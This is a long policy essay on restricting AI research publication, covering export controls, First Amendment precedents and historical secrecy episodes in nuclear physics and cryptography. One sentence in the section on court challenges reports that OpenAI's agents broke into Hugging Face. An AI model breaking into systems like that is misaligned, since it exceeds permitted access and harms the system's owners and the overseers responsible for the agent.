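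"Most" is probably too strong, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens and the ordinary deemed-export rule also exempts permanent residents. The figures show how much American AI has depended on immigrants, but not how many would leave because of a licence requirement.

Restrictions on publishing could also deter American researchers. Researchers like to work where they can publish, partly because papers show other employers how good they are, and Bostrom thinks this matters most to talented people at the start of their careers. Still, Anthropic generally withholds its capabilities research and has become one of the leading developers, so a company can evidently recruit researchers without letting them publish freely. Someone who wants to slow the whole field would also welcome the loss of researchers, unless they continued the same work in China.

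A dispute in March 2026 suggests how foreign researchers might react to restrictions. NeurIPS, whose foundation is based in California, published a handbook that linked to a US sanctions search tool. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reported that the policy effectively barred Chinese companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from submitting papers. According to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters, NeurIPS had previously barred only entities on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the US government has often used against militants and drug traffickers.

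*Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese scientific organizations reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and refuse to review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding travel to the conference and said that papers accepted there would no longer count as representative work in its evaluations.

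NeurIPS apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said the tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It replaced the link and clarified the policy.

US sanctions law still imposes a narrower bar on publication. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that this law forbids NeurIPS to provide to Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). NeurIPS also refuses papers from anyone it reasonably believes is affiliated with an SDN. Because the bar comes from sanctions law rather than export controls, the EAR's protection for manuscripts sent to reviewers doesn't help a sanctioned author.

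Chinese scientists remained involved in the conference. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reported on 2 December that Tie-Yan Liu, who heads an academy in Beijing, was due to speak at the main site in Sydney on 8 December. It described him as the first person to give an invited talk at the conference while employed by a university or research institute in mainland China. The episode is therefore poor evidence that restrictions drive researchers away permanently. It suggests that a government can respond to a restriction on its scientists within a week, and that a conference may exclude more people than the law requires because somebody linked to the wrong list.

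### Whether secrecy starts a race

Restricting research can draw attention to it. If American laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on a subject, or the government put it on a control list, foreign officials could reasonably guess that it was important and spend more on it. They would also have another reason to spend more, since they could no longer count on getting the results from America.

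Graylin and Rosenwasser think this second effect was already visible after the June order. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order may explain how the company advertised the model but not why it developed it.

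As longer-term evidence, they argue that after three years of American restrictions on chips, Chinese laboratories were closer to the frontier than before, because the restrictions had pushed them to build cheaper models and release them for free. It is hard to know what would have happened without the restrictions. If Aschenbrenner is right that they made computing much more expensive for Chinese laboratories, those laboratories might otherwise have caught up sooner.

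Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that China is in an all-out race. When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though the chip was better than the Chinese ones available to them. If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right, such a race can still be avoided, and American secrecy could help start it.

Kokotajlo disagrees. He used to fear that announcing a breakthrough would make rivals speed up, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can whatever American companies announce. He also expects the Chinese government to learn of a secret AGI project from its spies, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress was uninformed. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview, he recalls security experts at leading laboratories telling him that China had probably already penetrated those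 laboratories. His view weakens the case for hiding AGI from the public, but it also weakens the claim that secrecy provokes rivals, since they would be racing anyway.

Bostrom suggests another way openness might help. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners to win, and a firm habit of openness might persuade them that they will share. But the same openness brings all of them closer to the finish, which might leave the leader with less time to be careful.

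### What evidence would settle it

Most people on both sides favor publishing safety findings. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. The two sides disagree about how often safety work can be published without doing so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and more useful, which suggests that sometimes it can't.

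One could test this by giving engineers who train models a set of unpublished safety papers and asking them to find anything that would make their next model more capable or cheaper to train. If they found little in most of the papers, a laboratory could publish its safety research and withhold its other research, roughly as Anthropic says it does. If they found something useful in half of them, any rule strict enough to keep capabilities research secret would also block the publication of much of the safety research.

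It would also help to know how much safety work depends on published capabilities research. The leading companies have disclosed less and less about their training methods since about 2023, so researchers could check how many of the most useful safety papers by outsiders relied on a training method that a company had published, before and after that date. A fall in such work would support open publication, but it wouldn't prove much by itself, because companies have also hired many of the people who used to do it.

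Access is easier to study than publication. Two groups of outside experts could examine the same model for hidden flaws, but only one group would know how the company trained it. If both groups found the same flaws, Kokotajlo's compromise would provide most of the benefit of outside scrutiny while keeping the methods secret. If the informed group found many more, the company would have to show its training methods to many outsiders to get the same benefit, and any of those outsiders could leak them.

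## Whether a publication ban would survive in court

Even if a government decided that the evidence favoured secrecy, American courts could still strike down a publication ban. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, and this covers scientific writing. Judges are most suspicious of prior restraint, in which officials block publication instead of punishing the author afterwards.

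The Supreme Court set the modern rule on publication bans in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931. A Minnesota law let judges shut down scandalous newspapers, and the state had used it against Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, which accused Minneapolis officials of tolerating gangsters. The justices struck the law down by five votes to four, even though much of what Near printed was vicious. They allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

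Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. The newspapers won six to three. The Court's unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban, and all nine justices wrote separately. The test that lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. As Mark and Scher point out, classifying the papers had not been enough to stop the *Times*, so the government had to ask a court for an order, and classifying an AI finding would not be enough either.

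A paper on cheaper training would probably fail Stewart's test. For it to cause harm, a reader would have to gather chips and data and train a model, and then someone would have to misuse the model or lose control of it. Each step takes time and depends on other people's choices, so the damage would be neither direct nor immediate. Mark and Scher think a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence of danger, and in 2025 they saw none comparable to the evidence about nuclear weapons. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, and government lawyers could cite that incident, but it would be hard to blame on a published paper.

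Courts apply a different test to rules that stop short of a prior restraint, and the test depends on what the rule targets. A content-based rule singles out a topic or viewpoint. It gets strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule targets something other than the message, such as when an advertisement may run. It gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit. A ban on papers that explain how to train better models looks plainly content-based.

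The government sometimes wins even under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to Kurdish and Tamil organisations that the government had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld the law against such help, without requiring proof that either organisation planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help the government restrict models that could spread biological weapons, but that some judges would find loss of control too abstract. The law in *Holder* also left people free to publish whatever they liked independently of the listed groups, so the case better supports a ban on coaching a particular Chinese laboratory than a ban on posting a paper.

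### The closest precedents

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised Snuffle, a method of encrypting messages. He described it in a paper containing equations and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for both the paper and the code. In June 1995, after he had sued, it stopped claiming that the paper required a licence.

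Two of the three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. By then the Commerce Department controlled exports of civilian encryption, and it could refuse a licence whenever it thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The judges called this discretion boundless. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court. According to RCFP's *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, a report from a press-freedom group, the judges wanted any licensing scheme to hold up speech only for a brief, specified period and to allow a quick appeal in which the censor must prove the need for suppression.

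The Ninth Circuit also rejected the argument that the rules restricted only exports, which defenders of AI export controls might want to use. The majority replied that the case was about Bernstein's right to speak, not the right of foreigners to listen, and that the rules covered posting code on the internet anyway. They also rejected the argument that source code loses its protection because a computer can run it, because programmers also read it to learn each other's ideas. The third judge thought source code was mainly a tool. Internet Library, a digest of internet law, notes that one of the two judges in the majority saw merit in this view and suggested that the case might be appropriate for Supreme Court review.

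The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its 1999 opinion. The government loosened the encryption rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial judge. In 2003 she ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had no injury that entitled him to sue over the new rules. The withdrawn opinion doesn't bind any court, even in California, though judges elsewhere have cited its reasoning.

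The encryption rules were unusual because they removed the EAR's exclusions for published information and fundamental research. An ordinary EAR listing for training methods would keep both exclusions, which would make it much easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing. To ban publication, BIS would have to remove the exclusions for AI, and it would then be defending rules very similar to those Bernstein challenged.

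Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The trial judge accepted that programmers can use source code to exchange information, according to Internet Library, but thought it too functional for full First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed this ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges added that courts should consider what the code does when it runs. They didn't decide whether the export rules were valid, and sent the case back because the government had just amended the rules. Their holding binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but the leading AI laboratories are elsewhere.

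*United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), which binds California's federal courts, is more helpful to the government. Edler had sent a French firm its know-how for making missile parts without getting the required licence. The Ninth Circuit threw out the conviction but upheld the law by reading "technical data" narrowly, to cover only information significantly and directly related to specific items on the Munitions List. If the information also has peaceful uses, the law applies only when the sender knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient intends a military use. The judges warned that a broader reading could seriously impede scientific research and publishing.

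Most training methods would improve a model that drafts contracts as much as one that plans air strikes. A professor who posted such a method publicly would not be aiming it at a particular military recipient, so *Edler* would probably protect her. A company that sent the method privately to a Chinese military laboratory would be much easier to convict. In 2012 the same court upheld the conviction of Chi Mak, an engineer who had tried to send naval technology to China, and rejected his free-speech defence.

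In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the ITAR could not constitutionally require private cryptographers to get a license before disclosing their ideas. Their advice weakens the State Department's position that a company researcher needs approval before publishing technical data.

### An injunction and a takedown

In 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, granted the government an injunction that stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. Warren distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers because those papers were history, and because no statute had authorised the government to stop their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act provided for injunctions.

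Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and he considered that enough to justify blocking publication. A published AI insight would do similar harm by speeding up someone who already had the money and the engineers. Zhang and Henderson add that once Warren found the information dangerous, he seemed to assume that the magazine had reason to believe it would injure the United States. An AI company that has publicly warned about its own models would have a weak defense if other judges reasoned this way.

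*The Progressive* is a weak precedent, though. About six months after Warren's ruling, a newspaper, the Madison *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case before the appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the Supreme Court has never considered the born-secret rule. Nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, and Warren could also rely on a statute written for nuclear secrets. Congress has passed no such statute for AI.

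Defense Distributed, a Texas company, put plans for a 3D-printed pistol online in 2013. The State Department ordered the company to take them down under the ITAR, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The company sued in 2015, and the trial judge refused to suspend the order during the case. The Fifth Circuit upheld his refusal two to one in 2016.

The Fifth Circuit majority did not decide whether the files were speech. They reasoned that if the company eventually won, it would have lost its rights only for a time, whereas files released in the meantime could permanently harm national security. A judge who reasoned the same way about AI could keep a training method offline for years without deciding whether the ban was constitutional. The government settled the Fifth Circuit case in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. Several states then sued to keep the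 files offline. A rule issued in January 2020 was meant to move the files to the Commerce Department's controls, but an injunction delayed the move until 2021.

### A paper, training code, model weights and a memo

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco who found a cheaper way to train models has written a paper about the method and a program that implements it. Her company has used the program to train a model, and she has sent her manager a memo on which experiments worked.

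The researcher's paper has the best claim to protection. Even in Bernstein's case, the State Department gave up trying to control his paper. But Michel Paradis, in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), notes that courts have given the government more leeway to punish people for spreading instructions for crimes such as evading tax, making illegal drugs or carrying out a contract killing. Government lawyers might call her paper a set of instructions too, but training a better model is legal. The comparison would be closer if Congress first banned the training, as MIRI's draft treaty would require of its members.

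Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training code as well. Engineers write it in Python, a programming language that people can read, and they discuss it with each other and learn similar techniques in graduate courses. Mark and Scher expect a company's code to raise different questions from Bernstein's, because it is commercial property and he was an academic sharing his work. On its page for Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), MIRI calls the analysis a starting point and notes that Mark did most of the work while he was a fellow at another organisation and that the subject lay outside the MIRI team's expertise.

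Courts can uphold restrictions on code even when they treat it as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. In 2008 a judge in Arizona let a prosecution go ahead against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. BIS would have a fair chance of winning if it controlled only ready-to-run training code and left the paper unrestricted. But that control would achieve less, since a good engineer could rewrite the program from the paper.

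Scholars disagree most about weights. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling in Bernstein's case. They argue that nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and that the numbers instruct a machine, not a person. Alan Rozenshtein agrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He prints a toy model's source code beside its weights to show that a beginner can follow the code but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean. He also borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock, which isn't speech even though handing one over may be the best way to explain it.

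Rozenshtein allows exceptions for weights released as a protest against AI regulation and for restrictions that would stop people from using a model at all, as a ban on selling a video game would stop people from playing it. He thinks the second exception would seldom apply, since most users reach models through the cloud and don't need the weights.

Paradis, who lectures at Columbia Law School, believes nearly the opposite. He regards algorithms as instructions, which the government can often regulate under intermediate scrutiny. He regards weights as data, and argues that a language model's weights encode a huge, carefully selected collection of human writing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive activity. Paradis concludes that a law aimed at the size or release of language models should face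 strict scrutiny. He limits the argument to language models and excludes models trained on protein folding or Go.

He answers the objection that nobody can read weights by pointing out that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. The Constitution protects music even though music has no literal meaning. He also thinks weights carry a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.

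Paradis's reply about the CD answers the complaint that weights are unreadable, but it doesn't fully answer Rozenshtein. A CD plays back what the musicians recorded, whereas a model produces sentences that nobody chose, including ones that contradict each other. But Paradis can cite a Supreme Court precedent, *NetChoice*, that was decided three months after Rozenshtein's article came out. No court had ruled on weights when either wrote. If Paradis is right, the result would suit people who want to keep insights secret, since algorithms would be easier to restrict by law than weights.

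Civil-liberties groups would go further than either scholar. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), which represented Bernstein, argues that "code is speech" also counts against export controls on language models. Rozenshtein replies that the judges in Bernstein's case held only that something can be code and still be speech. It is unclear whether even a model's answers count as speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) objects to one of the first rulings on the question, in which a judge was not persuaded that words a language model strings together are speech.

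The memo is the easiest of the four to restrict as long as it stays private. The company doesn't want to publish it, so a rule against sending it abroad would resemble the control on know-how in *Edler* more than a ban on a book. The deemed-export rule for foreign colleagues is harder to defend because it restricts conversation inside the United States, but it covers a commercial exchange and not public debate. A restriction would also be harder to defend if somebody leaked the memo to a newspaper, because the newspaper has promised nothing to the company or the government and would rely on the Pentagon Papers case.

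### Authority, court review and time

The major questions doctrine would also require the government to have clear authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher rely mainly on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

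BIS is in a stronger position than the EPA was, because the 2018 Act directs it to control emerging technologies. But the Act gives BIS power over exports, and BIS would be claiming a much broader power if it used the Act to keep a paper from American readers.

Even applying export controls to the use of a finished model stretches the wording of existing law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model "releases" any technology when it replies to a foreign user, and a lawsuit over the June 2026 directive turns on the same issue. The essay also explains why the President couldn't easily use his emergency economic powers instead. Congress has barred him from using them to control "informational materials", and it would be hard to argue that a scientific paper falls outside that category.

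Export law gives officials unusual protection from the courts. The 2018 Act exempts their decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency, much as the 1976 Act shields decisions about which items go on the Munitions List. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit cited both Acts when it refused to review the transfer of gun files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. People can still bring constitutional claims, and if they challenged a publication ban, the protection could weaken the government's case, because the judges in Bernstein's case listed the lack of court review among the defects they found.

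The same exemption would let BIS skip much of the eight-month process that Mark and Scher describe for ordinary rules, but it wouldn't make the rule easier to draft. A category broad enough to cover future methods, such as "methods that make training more efficient", would give officials the kind of discretion judges dislike. A narrower category would soon be out of date, and Mark and Scher think an AI agency would have to revise its criteria often, with fresh evidence each time.

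Lawsuits are even slower. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and his case closed in 2003. At the rate of progress RAND cites, the computing power needed for a given result would fall more than 4,000-fold over a lawsuit of that length. By the time the case ended, the disputed research would be mainly of historical interest, whichever side won.

### Secrecy by agreement

The government has a much better record in court against people who promised secrecy. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Vietnam, had agreed when he joined the agency to submit anything he wrote about it for review before publication. In 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take all his profits from the book and upheld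 an order that he submit future writings for review.

A publication restriction on everyone would have to pass Stewart's test or strict scrutiny. Snepp had accepted his restriction in return for a job with access to secrets, so the Court asked only whether it was a reasonable way to protect an important interest. The government could put similar terms in the contracts of researchers who join a national AI project, receive security clearances or work with classified data. A company can do the same with a nondisclosure agreement, and the First Amendment hardly applies because it limits the government, not private employers.

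The law also limits the conditions the government can attach to research funding agreements. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington struck down a clause that required Stanford's researchers to get official approval before they published preliminary results from a federally funded project on an artificial heart. A clause covering one classified project would be more likely to survive in court than one imposed on every university department that takes a federal grant.

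An agreement also binds only the people who sign it. The San Francisco engineer's employer can enforce her promise, but it can't stop a student in Toronto who finds the same method from publishing it. If the government pressed every AI company to sign by threatening to withhold chips or contracts, a judge might decide that the promises were not voluntary.

### What would settle the question

Congress could improve a ban's chances in court by passing a new statute. The statute would have to name a few kinds of finding and the harm each could cause. It would also have to require officials to clear a manuscript within, say, two weeks or ask a judge to block publication. The judge could read the paper in private, and the government would have to prove the danger. Such a law would answer most of the objections in Bernstein's case, but it would still be a prior restraint, so the government might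 have to meet Stewart's test for each paper.

The other way is a test case, but governments have tended to avoid a final ruling. They changed the rules while Bernstein's and Junger's cases were on appeal, dropped the case against *The Progressive*, and settled with Defense Distributed. Officials may prefer to leave the threat untested, since it can discourage publication without a court order. Mark and Scher say officials also often avoid prosecuting leaks of classified information, because a trial could reveal more of it.

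A test case also needs someone who wants to publish and can afford to sue. The leading companies already withhold most of their training methods, so they would have little reason to go to court. A professor would be a more likely plaintiff, particularly one with a finished paper and a government letter forbidding her to post it. If she had no such letter, a judge might rule that she lacked standing to sue, as one did in Bernstein's case in 2003.

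## What happened when governments restricted research before

Few scientists who faced a publication restriction have challenged it in court. Most complied, found a way around it, or complained until officials gave up. Four earlier disputes, over nuclear physics, cryptography, military optics and bird flu, include examples of each response. Only the nuclear physicists kept an important result from a rival for years, and it is still uncertain how much difference that made.

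### Physicists and the chain reaction, 1939–45

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom could split when a neutron hit it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realized that if each split released more than one new neutron, the process could sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish their measurements of these neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who worked on the problem with him, later said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started secrecy in the field. Mark and Scher quote him as saying that Szilard was mostly responsible.

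The campaign failed within three months, and the Americans went back to publishing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its first results in March, then reported in April that each split uranium nucleus released between three and four neutrons. When Szilard's circle appealed again, the French answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already told the press about similar work. Presumably they also didn't want to lose the credit. By the end of April, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about what uranium might be used for.

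Szilard tried again in 1940, with Europe at war, to keep fission research out of print, and had more success. In February he held back his own paper. Fermi's group had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which determines whether graphite can slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. Fermi objected to withholding the result but reluctantly agreed. That summer, journal editors began sending papers on fission to a committee of scientists, who could ask authors to delay publication. Authors kept their claim to have been first. When the *Physical Review* published the discovery of plutonium in 1946, it included the date the paper had arrived, in January 1941.

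Arvin Quist, a classification expert whom Mark and Scher cite, thought the graphite measurement was probably the most important result the physicists withheld. He believed the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen it.

There are reasons to doubt that American secrecy about graphite kept Germany from building a bomb. The German measurement was probably wrong because the graphite contained impurities, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon pointed this out. The army's weapons office still preferred heavy water, because purifying graphite looked expensive. In 1942 it also decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. A published American figure would have removed one obstacle, but Germany would still have had to fund the factories.

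Restricting publication can also draw attention to the research it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He guessed that the physicists who had written them were now working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project. Supporters of open publication worry that a sudden stop in AI publications would have the same effect.

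By then the US government was replacing the physicists' agreement with guards, censorship and limits on what each worker could know. More than 100,000 people worked on the bomb, most of them without knowing what they were making. Their ignorance could have caused a serious accident. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, he found workers handling enriched uranium in solution in quantities that might have started a chain reaction. Nobody had told them that water lowers the amount needed for a chain reaction, so they thought they were safe because they had less than a bomb would need.

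The Manhattan Project compartmentalized information to limit what each person knew, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

### Did nuclear secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, nine states have nuclear weapons, and Mark and Scher know of no widely publicised report that a non-state group has obtained one. They think secrecy may have helped limit the spread, perhaps indirectly. The rival explanation is that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large, expensive plants can produce.

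In an experiment in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory hired a few young physicists who had doctorates but no access to nuclear secrets, and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. A country with a few good physicists could do the same, so it would lack the material rather than the design.

Soviet scientists had Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb in 1945 but did not test their own until August 1949, largely because they first had to find enough uranium and build a reactor. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. If so, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by about that long.

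Enriched uranium is scarce partly because the methods for making it are secret. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan used them to build its own plant, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If the European owners had published the designs, more countries would probably have tried to build plants. Secrecy seems to have worked better for a difficult industrial process than for a design that a few clever newcomers could work out for themselves.

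Treaties, inspections and American promises to defend allies also gave many countries reasons not to build a bomb, so neither secrecy nor scarcity explains the whole result. Still, even a year or two could matter a great deal in AI, since the developer in Bostrom's example needed only six months to make its system controllable.

### Cryptography, 1977–2000

Before the 1970s, the US government employed most of the country's cryptographers and owned their results. In 1976, two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

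This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or learn something about American codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that some American code machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing new ones to last until 2030.

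In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on encryption. He warned that the institute and its speakers might be breaking the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would have to defend them, and the government took no action.

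Patent law gave officials a stronger tool. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the patent office forbade him to tell anyone but federal agents how it worked. If he told anyone else, he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office did not say why it had issued the order, when it would end or how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Newspapers reported both cases, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

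The NSA also tried to influence who paid for the research. It told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over cryptography. The NSF found no such law, but agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for comment. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of RSA, the first practical public-key system, and suggested it might fund the work itself. Adleman was furious and, according to Fischer and colleagues, was ready to go public before Inman phoned him to apologise.

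The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to let the NSF review any results that might need classifying, and to wait up to 60 days for an answer. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated its own. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

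Inman originally wanted compulsory review of cryptography papers, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. A study group of academics, administrators and the NSA's own lawyer rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. They recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors could ignore the process altogether, or take disagreements to a five-member committee, with three members chosen by the President's science adviser and two by the NSA.

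Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review. He also doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes.

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that went through the system by 1982. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them and resolved both with the authors. Technology's Stories counts only 25 papers by that year, also without mishap. This is a good record, though the scientists weren't entirely free to refuse. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) recounted that Inman, who had moved to the CIA, twice told scientists that year that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practise it themselves.

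The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough would be published despite the review system. Something similar happened in 1989, when the agency asked Xerox to suppress a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox complied, but a reviewer leaked the paper on the internet, and the NSA withdrew its request. The system depended on everyone who saw a manuscript keeping quiet about it.

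Controls on encryption products lasted longer than the pressure on papers. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually only a weaker version abroad. The National Research Council found that many made only the weaker version, so their American customers got worse protection too. Foreign companies sold their own products, and studies estimated that American companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The Clinton administration loosened the rules in 1998 and much further in January 2000, while Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit was still in progress. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys of the 1990s, which attackers could exploit to read traffic.

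Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, worked out public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, but the secret lost most of its value in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman found the idea independently.

### Invention secrecy today

The government still uses the law behind the 1978 orders, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The patent office looks for applications that might harm national security if published and refers them to defence agencies, which have given it a classified list of sensitive subjects. If an agency objects, the office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can keep renewing it.

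Inventors can claim compensation for lost income, but they seldom succeed, because it is hard to prove that anyone would have bought an invention they were not allowed to tell anyone about. Fischer and colleagues found one exception, in which a court awarded two inventors $63,000.

The number of orders in force has grown steadily, from 5,445 in 2013 by the count of the Federation of American Scientists (2013) to 5,680 three years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The more recent growth is much faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives these figures for fiscal years, which end in September:

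| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in force at year's end | 5,915 | 5,976 | 6,057 | 6,155 | 6,471 |
| New orders | 45 | 61 | 87 | 125 | 356 |
| Orders withdrawn | 8 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 40 |
| New orders on private inventors | 21 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 0 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new secrecy orders in 2024, while the NSA requested only two. Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to pay for, so the restrictions fall mostly on the government's own contractors. Orders on private inventors would be easier to challenge as a prior restraint, but as of 2013 the Federation of American Scientists knew of no such challenge.

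The government doesn't publish the subjects of these orders, so some may already concern AI. But they are unlikely to keep much AI research secret, because researchers often post a method online before anyone applies for a patent, and a company that prefers to keep its method secret doesn't need to apply.

### Optics papers in San Diego, 1982–85

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration believed the Soviet Union was building weapons with Western technology, some of it picked up at scientific conferences. In August 1982 a society of optical engineers held a meeting in San Diego on laser communications and infrared optics. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department warned the society by telegram that some talks might break export rules. The next morning, Defense Department officials called speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the department had paid for their work and whether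 they had clearance for their papers.

Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* reports that participants withdrew more than 150 of 626 papers. A press report, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, puts the number at more than 90 of about 500. An engineer told Physics Today that the officials never asked for a withdrawal, but that the thought of the penalties was frightening enough.

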